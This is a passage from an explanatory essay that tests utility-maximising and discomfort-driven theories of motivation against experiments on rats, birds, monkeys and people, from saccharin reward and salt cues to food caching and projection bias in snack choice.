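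The experimenter still chooses which new conditions to try, and two models that make the same predictions for all of them remain tied. The most informative conditions therefore change a supposed cause directly. After fitting their model to ordinary sessions, Richman and colleagues used it to simulate activating thirst neurons in hungry mice. Both the simulated and the real mice switched from food to water on some occasions but not others.

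## Experiments that change need, taste and bodily state

When a hungry animal eats, it tastes the food and its hunger eases within the same few minutes, so its eating doesn't show which of the two it was after. Around 1950, psychologists began to separate taste from hunger relief by giving animals something sweet with no food value, or by putting food directly into the stomach so that the animal couldn't taste it.

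### Taste without food, and food without taste

Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby (1950) let hungry rats work for a solution of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. In Hull's theory, reward is a fall in a drive such as hunger, which saccharin does not reduce. The theory could allow for some initial interest if the rats associated sweetness with nourishing food, but that interest should fade as the saccharin repeatedly failed to feed them. Instead, the rats preferred saccharin to water, learned to run a maze for it, and kept the preference over repeated tests. A utility-maximising model can fit this result by giving sweetness a positive utility, but it could also have fitted indifference by setting that utility to zero, so the experiment tested only Hull's theory.

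Perhaps saccharin relieves something other than a lack of calories. Valenstein and Weber, in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, showed that it affects the body. They injected rats with insulin, which lowers blood sugar, at doses meant to kill about half of untreated animals, and let them drink saccharin, water or glucose. Across nine tests with 154 rats that drank saccharin or water, significantly more of the saccharin drinkers died, while glucose protected the rats that drank it. So researchers can't assume that a substance with no calories has no effect on an animal's needs. But this effect gives Hull little support, because if saccharin strengthens insulin, it should push a hungry rat's blood sugar further from its target.

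Neal Miller and Marion Kessen (1952) tested whether food can reward rats that don't taste it. Hungry rats with a tube in the stomach chose between two arms of a maze, one leading to milk and the other to salt water. Some rats drank the milk, while others received it through the tube. Hull's theory predicts that both groups will learn to choose the milk, because both get relief from hunger, whereas a theory in which only taste is rewarding predicts that the tube group will learn nothing. Both groups learned, and the rats that drank the milk learned faster.

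The difference in speed seems to come from taste, but relief could also explain it. M. Kohn had given rats 14 cubic centimetres of milk, either by mouth or straight into the stomach, and then measured how hard they would work for food. Milk by mouth reduced their hunger more, so the more rewarding route also gave more relief. A maximiser that values both taste and a full stomach would rank the two routes the same way.

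Other attempts to reward rats through the stomach were less successful. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) recounts how Holman tried to repeat an experiment in which rats had pressed a bar for liquid food delivered through a tube in the nose. The food was refrigerated and cooled the throat on its way down. When Holman warmed it, or used a tube that bypassed the throat, rats were much less likely to press. The few that fed themselves seemed to be licking and gnawing the bar, and when he used a retractable bar that gave them little chance to do so, the rats did not press for the food at all. They did press if each delivery came with a little weak saccharin, which they would not work for alone. Holman concluded in 1968 that food in the stomach makes the accompanying sensations in the mouth more rewarding, rather than rewarding bar pressing directly.

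More recent experiments by de Araujo and colleagues, which Sclafani also describes, do not rule out Holman's explanation, though they seem to at first. Mice licked a dry metal spout for fat delivered to the stomach, and adjusted their licking to the fat's concentration so that they took in roughly the same number of calories each hour. But licking a spout stimulates the mouth, much as gnawing a bar does. Nobody seems to have repeated Holman's retractable-bar test with the doses of fat and sugar that work well in mice.

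Holman also found that food in the stomach can change which flavours rats like. He gave hungry rats one flavour of saccharin followed by food through the tube, and another followed by water. They came to prefer the flavour that had preceded food, though the preference was only about 65% and appeared only in the first 20 minutes of the test. Holman regarded this as a test of Hull's theory. But in 1988 Sclafani and Nissenbaum used infusions of a starch-based sugar and got a preference of 96% in rats that had unlimited ordinary food, although these rats presumably became a little hungry between meals during the 24-hour sessions.

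An experiment with hungry mice separated the effect of sensing a nutrient from the effect of gaining energy. The mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a form of glucose their bodies could not use, but not one paired with fructose, which does provide energy. Sclafani attributes the difference largely to a gut sensor that binds glucose but not fructose. If reward were the actual relief of an energy deficit, the mice should have learned to prefer the flavour paired with fructose instead.

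### Taste as a forecast of relief

Keramati and Gutkin amend Hull's theory by basing reward on the fall in drive that an animal expects from taste and smell. If food changes the animal's internal state $H_t$ by an amount $K_t$, but the animal expects a change of $\hat K_t$, the reward is

$$r = D(H_t) - D(H_t + \hat K_t),$$

although the body itself still changes by the true amount, $K_t$. The table works this out for an animal with a hunger of 4, a drive equal to the square of its hunger, and portions that relieve hunger by 1 or by nothing.

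| Portion | Expected relief | True relief | Reward | Hunger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar by mouth | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Saccharin by mouth | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Sugar into the stomach | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Saccharin is therefore as rewarding as sugar, and sugar that the animal cannot taste is not rewarding at all, even though it reduces hunger.

Keramati and Gutkin apply the model to an experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which gave water by mouth to one group and straight into the stomach to another. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they had drunk enough. The second group never adopted it, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. In a related experiment, the animals stopped responding once they had received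 a certain total amount of water, whichever way it arrived. The simulated animals behaved similarly, because they learn from the relief they expect but stop according to the relief they actually get. The model also makes the new prediction that animals will become sated sooner if they receive more of their water by mouth, because each peck then seems more worthwhile.

The amended model has more trouble explaining Miller and Kessen's result. If milk that rats can't taste has an expected relief of zero, the rats should not have learned which arm led to it. A defender could let sensors in the gut contribute to the estimate of relief, which would also explain why mice learn from glucose that they can't use. That is plausible, but setting $\hat K$ by looking at what animals work for would again define reward as whatever animals seek.

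An animal that learned from experience should gradually lower its estimate of how well saccharin feeds it, but Keramati and Gutkin allow that evolution, rather than learning, may have set some of these estimates. An estimate that experience cannot correct is hard to distinguish from a plain liking for sweetness, though the two can differ in how they vary with hunger. In the example, the reward for saccharin falls from 7 at a hunger of 4 to 1 at a hunger of 1, and to −1 when the animal is full, whereas a liking that did not depend on hunger would add the same amount each time. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary hunger and keep the taste the same, or vary some other need that changes how the animal responds to a taste.

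### A cue for salt

Salt suits these experiments because laboratory rats almost never run short of it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a metal lever appeared with a particular sound, very salty liquid would be squirted into their mouths. The liquid was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats reacted to it with disgust. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and another lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

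Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that produce the bodily signals of salt shortage. The next day, they showed the rats the levers again without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had never tasted the liquid while short of salt. Their interest in the other two levers did not rise, so the change was not just general excitement.

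If the salty liquid had a fixed utility, the rats would go on avoiding its cue, so the result refutes that assumption. Hull's theory fails too, because in his equation drive multiplies habit, and the rats had no habit of approaching this lever. If animals stored a value for each cue and revised it only after new experience, the rats would avoid the lever until they had tasted the salt again.

The expected-relief model allows the change if the animal remembers what the cue predicts and recalculates the reward from its present state. Suppose the liquid raises body salt by 3 and the drive is the square of the distance between body salt and its target. Drinking would raise the drive from 0 to 9 in a rat at its target, a reward of −9, and lower it from 9 to 0 in a rat that is 3 short, a reward of 9. The rat need not relearn anything about the lever, but it must already treat the taste of salt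 as a remedy for salt shortage. That connection is presumably inborn, since nothing in the rat's life could have taught it. A state-dependent utility function can also produce this reversal, but unless it specifies how value changes with salt level, it would have allowed continued avoidance too.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* also uses salt cues to show how a change in bodily state can turn a cue's value from negative to positive without new learning. This rules out some simple models of need, such as one in which shortage only multiplies a stored value by a positive number. Multiplication could change a cue's value from −5 to −50 or −1, but could never make it positive. Need must instead add to the stored value, or the animal must recalculate it.

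The rats' behaviour at the lever fits neither model very well. In training, the salty liquid arrived whatever the rat did, so approaching and gnawing the lever neither brought it nor hastened it. An agent that chooses acts by their expected outcomes had no more reason to gnaw the lever than to sit still, whether it wanted relief or the highest utility. Robinson and Berridge explain the approach by the incentive value that the lever takes on from the salt it predicts. One could fit the utility-maximising model to this behaviour by assuming that the rats enjoy gnawing the lever, but only after seeing them do it.

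Once the rats' salt levels had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, though it did not repel them quite as much as before. They had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test. The attraction therefore depended at least partly on their current need for salt and was not a new habit left by the shortage.

### When a new need is not enough

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found in the 1990s that hunger does not always change the value of a food so quickly. In one type of experiment, well-fed rats learned to press a lever for a food that was new to them. The experimenters later made the rats hungry and let them press without delivering any food, so that they couldn't learn more about it during the test. Hunger did not make them press more unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Balleine and Dickinson called this incentive learning, meaning that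 an animal has to taste a food in its new state before it changes how hard it works for that food.

Simple versions of both models predicted instead that a hungry rat would press more at once. A maximiser should do so if food has a higher utility when it is hungry and it knows this. A discomfort-driven rat should too, since hunger is now its most pressing need and the lever has always brought food. Hull's equation gives the same prediction, because drive has gone up and the habit is already there.

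Both models can accommodate the result by supposing that the rat doesn't yet know what the food would do for it. On the discomfort-driven model, a rat that has eaten the food only when full has no reason to expect it to relieve hunger. On the utility-maximising model, the rat is acting on an out-of-date utility. With this change, both models predict that eating the food once while hungry will be enough to change the rat's pressing. The experiment is therefore evidence about how animals learn what to expect, but gives little reason to prefer either model.

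Robinson and Berridge's rats only had to react to a cue, whereas Balleine and Dickinson's had to do something to get food, which may explain some of the difference. But van Swieten and Bogacz note that animals short of salt also work harder for it, and treat this effect as needing no earlier experience of shortage. An inborn link between lacking salt and liking its taste would explain both findings. Rats could hardly have such a link for a particular laboratory pellet, so they have to learn it by eating the pellet.

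### Remembered hunger

If animals learn the value of food by eating it in a particular state, they might carry that value into later choices even when their state has changed. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* (2004), Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik taught twelve wild-caught starlings to peck two coloured keys for food. In separate sessions, each bird used one key when hungry and the other after being fed. Both keys gave the same food and the same number of rewards. When the birds could choose between the keys, they preferred the one they had used when hungrier.

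Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, report that starlings do this whether they are hungry or fed when tested. Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer (2006) found the same in locusts. According to *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, the insects preferred food they had eaten when short of energy, regardless of how hungry they were when they chose. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, a review of the starling work, reports consistent results in fish and pigeons too.

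A fixed utility of food predicts no preference, because both keys give the same food. A utility that depends on present hunger also predicts none, because the bird is equally hungry when it chooses, whichever key it pecks. The discomfort rule makes the same prediction if the bird correctly expects equal relief from each key. The preference is therefore evidence against any model, utility-maximising or discomfort-driven, in which the bird chooses only by what each option will do for it now.

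An agent that remembers how much relief each key brought would make the same choice as the starlings, provided that its drive rises increasingly steeply with hunger. Suppose a portion of food reduces hunger by 2. If the drive is the square of hunger, the portion brings relief of 28 at a hunger of 8 but only 12 at a hunger of 4, so the agent prefers the key it encountered at a hunger of 8. If the drive equals hunger, the portion brings relief of 2 in both cases and the agent has no preference. The starlings' choices are therefore evidence about how drive changes with hunger, as well as about memory.

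But a maximiser could have remembered the same numbers as gains in utility. If utility is the drive with its sign reversed, a utility gain of 28 and relief of 28 are the same quantity. Marsh and colleagues suggest that an animal values an option by how much it improved the animal's fitness (its prospects of surviving and breeding) in the past, a hypothesis that fits either description.

The birds may also have remembered pleasure. Berridge describes how hunger makes food more enjoyable and cold makes warmth more enjoyable, an effect that the physiologist Michel Cabanac named alliesthesia. To separate remembered pleasure from remembered relief, an experimenter could give animals one sweet, calorie-free drink when they are hungry and another when they are less hungry. Neither drink would relieve hunger, so an animal that remembered only relief would have no preference. In such experiments with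 flavoured saccharin or sugar solutions, rats have sometimes preferred the flavour they drank when less hungry. Neither remembered relief nor remembered pleasure predicts this, but the result may not apply to starlings choosing between coloured keys.

Effort can have the same effect as hunger. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* discusses an experiment in which starlings made either four or sixteen one-metre flights to earn the same food, and later preferred the cue that had followed sixteen. Flying uses energy, so the food may have brought more relief after the longer task. But the paper's model predicts the same preference without including hunger, because value from the earlier steps of a task builds up and carries over to the last step. The preference is therefore good evidence that a cue's history affects later choices, but weaker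 evidence that what the birds stored was relief.

Such memories can also lead an animal to choose the worse option. Pompilio and Kacelnik extended their experiment to food sources that differed in delay, and found that starlings could prefer the source with the longer wait if they had been hungrier when they learned about it. A bird that compared only the present results of its options would have taken the quicker food, whether it was maximising utility or reducing discomfort.

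### Leaving a warm shelter

Most of these animals lacked something when they learned or chose. Isaac Watts, the English hymn writer and theologian, objected to Locke that beings who lack nothing also act. He asked what uneasiness makes a man will to go on with his house, company and trade when he is perfectly satisfied with them. Watts knew Locke had already conceded that present satisfaction is the motive for continuing, but he replied that willing to continue is as much an act of will as willing to change. He added that it would sound profane to say that uneasiness moved God to create heaven and earth or moves the angels to obey.

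The contented man is a fair objection to the claim that uneasiness determines every act of will, but not to the narrower claim that only uneasiness makes people change what they are doing. Watts's example of God does challenge the narrower claim, at least for readers who share his theology, because creating a world is a change. The closest laboratory case is an animal that has everything it needs but still makes an effort to get something better.

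*Pleasure* (Cabanac, 1991) describes an experiment that Cabanac and Johnson published in 1983. They trained rats for several weeks to eat only between ten o'clock and noon. Once a week, during those two hours, the rats could also get tastier food 16 metres away, at the end of a zigzag maze. On test days, the shelter was warm and had as much ordinary food as the rats could eat, while a strong wind at −15°C blew through the maze. Every rat ran out to the tasty food, ate briefly, hurried back to get warm, and went out again. With the tastiest foods, rats ate up to half of their day's nourishment in the cold, and some got frostbite on their ears and tails. When the food was less tasty, they went out only once or twice and didn't stay as long.

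The rats were not quite Watts's contented beings, because they had gone 22 hours without food when the session began. But they could have satisfied their hunger without leaving the warmth. If they acted only to relieve hunger, and the tasty food relieved it no better than the ordinary food, they had no reason to go out.

The evidence against a strict largest-need rule is that Cabanac and Johnson's rats stayed longer at the feeder when the food tasted better. The rule can explain why they ran back and forth. A hungry rat might go to the feeder if it expected more relief there, and return home once cold became the larger need. But suppose a rat arrives with a hunger of 6, its discomfort from cold rises from 0 by 1 each minute, and we ignore the little hunger that it loses in a short meal. Under the strict rule, only the two needs matter, so the rat leaves after about six minutes whatever it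 is eating. If the tastier food were also more filling, the rat would leave sooner. A rat that weighs the pull of the food against the cold would stay longer for tastier food, for example eight minutes if the pull were 8 and three if it were 3.

A defender of the largest-need rule could say that each food arouses its own craving, which is stronger for tastier food. This fits Locke's idea of uneasiness, which includes the discomfort of wanting an absent good. With only two motives, a rat that obeys the stronger one behaves like a rat that subtracts one from the other, since both leave when cold outweighs craving. They would differ if, for example, the craving were 5, the cold 4, and a loud noise at the feeder added a discomfort of 3. The first rat would stay, because 5 is more than either discomfort alone, while the second would leave, because the discomforts total 7.

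Swiergiel and Cabanac (1988), in *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l'aliment sur le comportement alimentaire*, changed the energy content of the food instead. Seven rats that had to feed at −15°C ate the same weight of food whether it was rich or poor in energy. Rats eating to make up an energy deficit should have eaten more of the poorer food. A defender of the discomfort-driven model could reply that two hours is too short for the rats to feel the difference. If so, they were using taste or fullness as a rough guide to energy.

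### Ratings made before the choice

People can rate their discomfort in advance, which gives a measure of uneasiness that doesn't depend on what they later do. Cabanac had twelve people play a video game for an hour and rate their pleasure every five minutes. In a separate session they sat in a room that cooled from 25°C to 7°C over an hour, and rated how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature was. Finally, they played the game in the cooling room and could leave whenever they liked. Cabanac predicted that each person would leave when the pleasure of the game and the displeasure of the cold added up to zero.

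The predicted and actual times correlated at about 0.98, and people typically left a few minutes later than predicted. Their heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when they would leave. If only cold discomfort mattered, each person would have left at a fixed level of it, however much they were enjoying the game. The discomfort-driven model can explain the delay only by counting the loss of the game as a discomfort too, but the volunteers had rated the game as a pleasure. This is better evidence for incentive value than the rats' frostbite, because the ratings came from separate sessions. It doesn't show that people add up their motives, however, because two opposed motives sum to zero when they are equally strong, so someone who simply followed the stronger motive would leave at the same moment.

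Another of Cabanac's experiments involved two discomforts that could vary separately. People walked on a treadmill at five slopes and five speeds, and rated the discomfort in their chest and in their legs. In other sessions they had to climb 300 metres. The experimenter set either the speed or the slope, and the walker adjusted the other. The walkers' settings closely followed the pattern of the two ratings' sum. Under a strict largest-need rule, a walker whose legs hurt more than their chest would adjust the treadmill to spare their legs, however much discomfort this added in their chest, until the chest hurt more. Cabanac compared the settings with the sum of the ratings but not with the larger of the two, so the experiment supports the idea that people add discomforts together but does not exclude the largest-need rule.

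## Acting for a need not yet felt

Cabanac's walkers weighed discomforts they already felt. The two models' predictions differ more sharply for an agent that is comfortable now but will be in need later, such as someone who isn't yet thirsty and is deciding whether to pack water for a hot walk. A maximiser packs it if the thirst it would prevent outweighs the nuisance of carrying it, while an agent that follows the discomfort rule leaves it at home.

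Locke's reply is that the thought of future thirst makes the walker uneasy now. The psychologists Atance and Meltzoff similarly proposed that people think about the future because they already desire some future goal. In *The evolution of foresight* (2007), Suddendorf and Corballis answer that thinking about other times may not always involve emotion, since some of what people remember is banal.

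The reply needs to specify how strong the unease is. If the unease always equals the expected benefit of packing, the discomfort-driven model makes the same predictions as the maximising model. If researchers can assume whatever strength would explain the choice, the reply fits any behaviour. To test the reply, they need a sign of unease that they can detect before the choice, such as a rating of worry, sweating palms or a raised level of a stress hormone. The sign should be stronger in people who go on to prepare more, and should fade once they have packed the bottle.

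Even that would not be conclusive, because a maximiser might worry about thirst without the worry affecting what she does. A better test would change the unease without changing the forecast. Suppose a calming drug made walkers stop packing water, although they still predicted the same thirst and were no more forgetful than usual. Unease would then seem to have moved them to pack it. If they packed as before, Locke's reply would be wrong about them.

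### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

In 1985 the psychologists Doris Bischof-Köhler and Norbert Bischof proposed that non-human animals cannot anticipate a need they do not currently have. If this Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is right, the discomfort rule is right about when every animal except humans acts. An animal that had just drunk its fill could not act in order to prevent thirst tomorrow.

An inherited tendency to hoard would make animals store food for the winter even if they could not forecast their needs, so this behaviour does not clearly refute the hypothesis. Suddendorf and Corballis point out that an animal may hoard before it has lived through a winter. In one experiment, rats kept storing food in parts of a maze where it regularly spoiled or disappeared, although they avoided those places when looking for food.

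Suddendorf and Corballis therefore apply the hypothesis only to flexible, non-instinctive behaviour. This restriction is reasonable, but it could let a defender dismiss any apparent counterexample as instinct, so it matters that they also describe what would count against the hypothesis. An animal that isn't thirsty would have to secure a drink for a situation that will make it thirsty. The case would be stronger if the same animal passed similar tests with hunger and temperature, in different places and over different delays.

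Mulcahy and Call (2006) came close to such a test with bonobos and orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get grapes from an apparatus. The apes could take a tool into a waiting room and bring it back an hour later. On average they returned with a suitable one in 7 of 16 trials, and one orangutan did so in 15. But the apes presumably wanted grapes the whole time, so even if they foresaw how to get them later, they didn't have to foresee a desire they didn't yet have.

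Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006) created a new need by using dates, which make animals thirsty. Two squirrel monkeys with no water available chose between four pieces of date and one. Water came after three hours if they took four, and after half an hour if they took one. Over repeated trials the monkeys shifted from four pieces to one, while rats did not. The monkeys may have foreseen their thirst, but because the shift was gradual, they could also have learned from the thirst that followed earlier choices. Suddendorf and Corballis add that a monkey with foresight could have taken four pieces, eaten one or two, and saved the rest until the water came.

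### What scrub-jays store

Western scrub-jays hide food and recover it later, so researchers can see what the birds store when they are full. In an experiment by Raby and colleagues (2007), eight jays alternated between waking in a compartment that always had breakfast and waking in one that never did. During this training they got only powdered food, which they couldn't store. One evening, without warning, they got food they could store. According to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, they put about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, although they were full.

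The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation, now called compensatory caching, in which jays tend to store food where they have found little of it before. This would spread their supplies without any planning for the next morning. Suddendorf and Corballis also object to how Raby and colleagues analysed the results. Half the birds had eaten breakfast on the day of the test, so on the alternating schedule they should have expected none the next day, while the other half should have expected some. If the birds were planning for that particular morning, the two groups should have behaved differently, but the analysis combined them.

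Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) changed the birds' desires directly. They used specific satiety, in which an animal that has just eaten a lot of one food loses interest in it but still wants other foods. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (Thom and Clayton, 2014) describes the procedure. The experimenters fed jays plenty of either peanuts or kibble and then let them store both. Before the birds recovered their stores, the experimenters fed them plenty of the other food. A jay that was tired of peanuts when it stored food would therefore want peanuts rather than kibble when it came back.

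Storing food doesn't relieve hunger, so a jay that strictly followed the discomfort rule would have no reason to store either food. But scrub-jays have a separate drive to store, which persists even when they never get the food back. A looser discomfort-driven model could include this drive, with the bird's present appetite determining which food it stores.

On the first trial the jays stored less of the food they were tired of, as this version predicts. Thom and Clayton report that on the second and third trials the birds switched to storing the food they would want at recovery. On the first trial the birds could not yet know what they would be fed before recovery, so that trial isn't evidence against foresight. But it also gave them a chance to learn which food was worth storing.

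*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) explains how the birds might have learned this without foresight. A jay that finds peanuts just when it wants them may remember having stored them there, and so become more likely to store peanuts there again. The bird needs a good memory but doesn't have to imagine a future desire. This explanation doesn't work for Raby's birds, which had only one chance to store. Compensatory caching explains Raby's results but not the switch between trials, so critics need two explanations for findings that foresight alone would explain.

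Researchers also disagree about what Correia's birds did. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, a 2019 review, reports Suddendorf and Corballis's objection that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. This objection is hard to reconcile with the switch that Thom and Clayton describe. The two accounts could both be accurate if the birds stored less of the food they would later be tired of but no more of the other.

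Amodio and colleagues tested foresight against compensatory caching in Eurasian jays, relatives of scrub-jays. In one of their two experiments, each bird visited three compartments in rotation for nine days and found food every other day. One compartment might be empty on day 1, stocked on day 4 and empty again on day 7. A bird making up for past shortages would store food in that compartment because it was usually empty, whereas a bird that had worked out the pattern would store food elsewhere because it would expect that compartment to be stocked on day 10.

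The jays did neither, and the best description of their choices was that they spread their stores evenly. The other experiment, which used two kinds of food, had the same result. These results count against compensatory caching, at least in Eurasian jays. They are weaker evidence against foresight, since a bird might be able to plan for tomorrow's breakfast but not follow two overlapping cycles.

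Tests on other species have had mixed results. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that the breakfast result did not replicate in Canada jays, but that Eurasian jays appeared to store food for a later need that conflicted with their present one. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, reports that rhesus macaques, like rats, appear to fail the kind of test that the squirrel monkeys passed.

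In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) asked whether the evidence requires foresight. Their simulated jays never imagine a future meal. They have a separate hunger for each food, a memory of what they stored where and when, and a tendency to store each food in each place. That tendency grows slowly while the bird is hungry for the food and the place is available. It also rises when the bird recovers good food from the place, and falls when the food is gone or spoiled.

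Brea and colleagues fitted this model to 28 experiments, and it did at least as well as a rival model that plans by replaying remembered events. When they simulated ten times as many birds as the real experiments used, the model reproduced 85–90% of the most important statistical results. Some of this success may come from the model's flexibility, because they adjusted it separately for each experiment and no single setting captured the large differences between experiments. Still, birds that respond only to present hunger and past results can apparently act as if they foresaw their needs. Brea and colleagues also suggest that the Canada jay experiment, with only six birds, may have been too small to detect the effect.

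A harder test would require a jay to combine two things it had learned separately. Suppose it learned, on days when it stored nothing, that a certain sound meant a large meal of kibble the next morning. The first time it heard the sound while storing food, a jay with foresight should favour peanuts. Brea's simulated jays would not, because they would never have stored food after that sound and found out what followed.

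Thom and Clayton found no sign in their own experiments that jays consider how soon they will get their food back. Eight jays stored about the same number of worms in each of three trays, which came back after 1, 25 or 49 hours. In a second experiment, birds stored an average of 5.24 worms when the tray came back after 7 minutes and 4.97 when it came back after 26 hours. A maximiser that prefers to eat sooner should have favoured the shorter delays, but the birds may not have learned which delay to expect.

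### Warming up before the cold

Some preparation involves no choice. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin later modelled, researchers injected rats every day with ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. They took each rat's temperature every 30 minutes for two hours after the injection. It fell markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days.

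On the ninth day, the researchers presented the cue without the injection, and the rats' temperature rose significantly above normal. Reduced sensitivity to ethanol would not explain a rise that occurred without ethanol. The rats had learned to warm up at the cue, which offset the cooling when ethanol followed. After four days without ethanol, this response had weakened, and the next injection again cooled them more.

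When the cue came, the rats' temperature was normal, so a system that corrected only present deficits would have done nothing. Warming up at first moved the rats away from normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to warm up in advance because it adds up the discounted changes in drive over the next 24 hours. Suppose the response warms the rat by 1 degree, the ethanol cools it by 2, and the drive is the square of the distance from normal.

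| At the cue | Drive over time | Total reward, $g = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Warm up | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −0.19 |
| Do nothing | 0, 0, 4, 0 | −0.36 |

A far-sighted agent warms up because two small deviations are better than one large one, while a short-sighted agent does nothing because it compares an immediate loss of 1 with no loss. Keramati and Gutkin similarly argue that theories that multiply a cue's learned value by the animal's present need cannot explain the warming, since the animal has no present need when the cue appears.

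Another theory, predictive homeostasis or allostasis, holds that a forecast changes the target. If the cue raised a rat's target from 38 to 39 degrees, a rat at 38 would have a deficit of 1 degree, and ordinary correction would warm it. This resembles Locke's reply, because the forecast creates a shortfall in the present. Researchers could test the theory by offering the rat a warm corner it had never used. A rat with a raised target should go there when the cue appears, whereas a rat that had learned only to warm its body should not.

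Neither explanation requires the rat to feel anything. A heating system can switch on at five in the morning because frost is forecast for seven, without feeling cold or worried. It calculates a future error, or raises its target, and acts on the result. A rat's nervous system could do the same. To show that the rats were uncomfortable, researchers would need separate evidence, such as attempts to escape from the cue.

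The ethanol experiment shows that a body can correct a deficit before it arises, but it provides little evidence about choice, because a rat does not choose its body temperature the way it chooses to press a lever. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, whereas allostasis, on their reading, allows only reflexes in response to such cues.

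### Snacks for next week

Researchers can vary present and future hunger separately by asking people to choose food for a stated later time. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to receive in a week, either fruit, such as apples, or something less healthy, such as crisps or a Mars bar. Some people chose just after lunch, when they were full, and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack would arrive at one of these two times of day. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) gives the share of people who chose an unhealthy snack.

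| When choosing | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

The snack was a week away, so no choice could relieve anyone's present hunger. Under the strict discomfort rule, people would have had no reason to prefer one snack to another. If they were maximisers who predicted their tastes correctly, only their hunger at delivery would have mattered. Both present and expected hunger affected their choices. Expecting to be hungry at delivery raised the share choosing an unhealthy snack by 36 percentage points among people who were hungry when they chose and 30 among those who were full. Being hungry at the time of choice raised it by 22 points among people who expected to be hungry at delivery and 16 among those who expected to be full.

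People therefore considered their future hunger but were also influenced by their present hunger. Time of day might explain part of the influence of present hunger, since people are often more tired as well as hungrier late in the afternoon. Locke could still say that the thought of next week's hunger made people uneasy, but he would need to explain why it affected people who had just eaten lunch in this way.

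Loewenstein and his co-authors call the influence of the present state projection bias. People understand which way their tastes will change, but underestimate how much. If $u(c,s)$ is the utility of consuming $c$ in state $s$, then someone now in state $s'$ predicts it to be

$$\tilde u(c,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s').$$

The number $\alpha$ ranges from 0, for someone who predicts their future tastes correctly, to 1, for someone who expects them to be the same as their present ones.

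Suppose a chocolate bar has a utility of 10 for a woman when she is hungry and 4 when she is full, while an apple has a utility of 6 in both states. She is hungry now and is choosing a snack to eat later, when she will be full. If her $\alpha$ is 0.4, she predicts that the bar will have a utility of $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 10 = 6.4$, so she orders it. When it arrives, she would rather have the apple. If her $\alpha$ were 0.3, she would predict 5.8 and order the apple.

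If we treat the percentages as utilities, the snack choices give a rough estimate of the size of the bias. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest using the choices of people whose hunger was the same at both times as the measure of true preferences, which gives 78% for hungry people and 26% for full people, a difference of 52 points. Without bias, hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should have dropped to 26%, but they dropped only to 42%. They fell 16 points short out of 52, so $\alpha$ is about 0.31. Full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry fell 22 points short, which gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.42.

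An experiment with coffee mugs gives similar figures. People given a mug asked an average of $6.37 for it, while people without one offered $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, even though accurate guesses earned them money. These guesses give $\alpha$ values of about 0.46 and 0.44. The guesses were about other people, but a separate study found that people also underestimated the price they themselves would ask once they owned a mug.

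Other evidence is harder to interpret. Hungry shoppers buy more food, but according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, this isn't unambiguous evidence of projection bias. A hungry shopper may, for example, plan to eat some of the food on the way home. Loewenstein and colleagues also mention a possible exception to the rule that people at least correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but tend to find it more irritating over time.

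The formula also applies to purchases outside the laboratory. If someone's enjoyment of a durable good varies from day to day, projection bias makes them value it too highly on good days and too little on bad ones. When people have several chances to buy, these errors lead them to buy too much on average, because buying something is usually easier than returning it. A sales record could reveal the bias if it included the buyer's state at the time, or something that affects it, such as the weather.

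Projection bias thus combines foresight with present feeling, but it does not combine the two models of action. Even when $\alpha$ is 1, the woman choosing a snack plans for next week, though she judges the options by today's appetite. If she followed the discomfort rule, she would have no reason to choose a snack for next week. The number $\alpha$ measures how far her present state distorts her forecast, but it does not show whether she acts on that forecast to gain a pleasure or to relieve a worry.

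Projection bias is another possible explanation for why Locke's drunkard breaks his resolutions. When he resolves in the morning to stay at home, he isn't thirsty for wine, so he may underestimate the evening's craving and see little need to keep wine out of reach. We could test this by asking him to predict his craving each morning and rate it each evening. If his predictions were accurate and he still went to the tavern after resolving to stay at home, projection bias would not explain the failure.

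## Evidence from the brain circuits for hunger and thirst

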